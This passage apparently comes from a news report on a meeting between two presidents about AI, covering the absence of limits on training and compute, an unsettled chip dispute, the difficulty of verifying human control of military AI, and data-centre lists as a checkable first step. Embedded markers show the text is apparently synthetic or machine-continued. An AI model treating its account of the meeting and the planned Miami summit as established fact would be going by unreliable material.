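The governments announced no limit on training, compute or the speed of development, and no way to verify one. They also did not settle their dispute over chips, which China's account of the meeting doesn't mention. Human control of military AI would be especially difficult to verify, because an army could change its software after an inspector left. A list of each country's largest data centres would be a more practical first step, since each side could check much of it by satellite without either having to reveal its models. The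 two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
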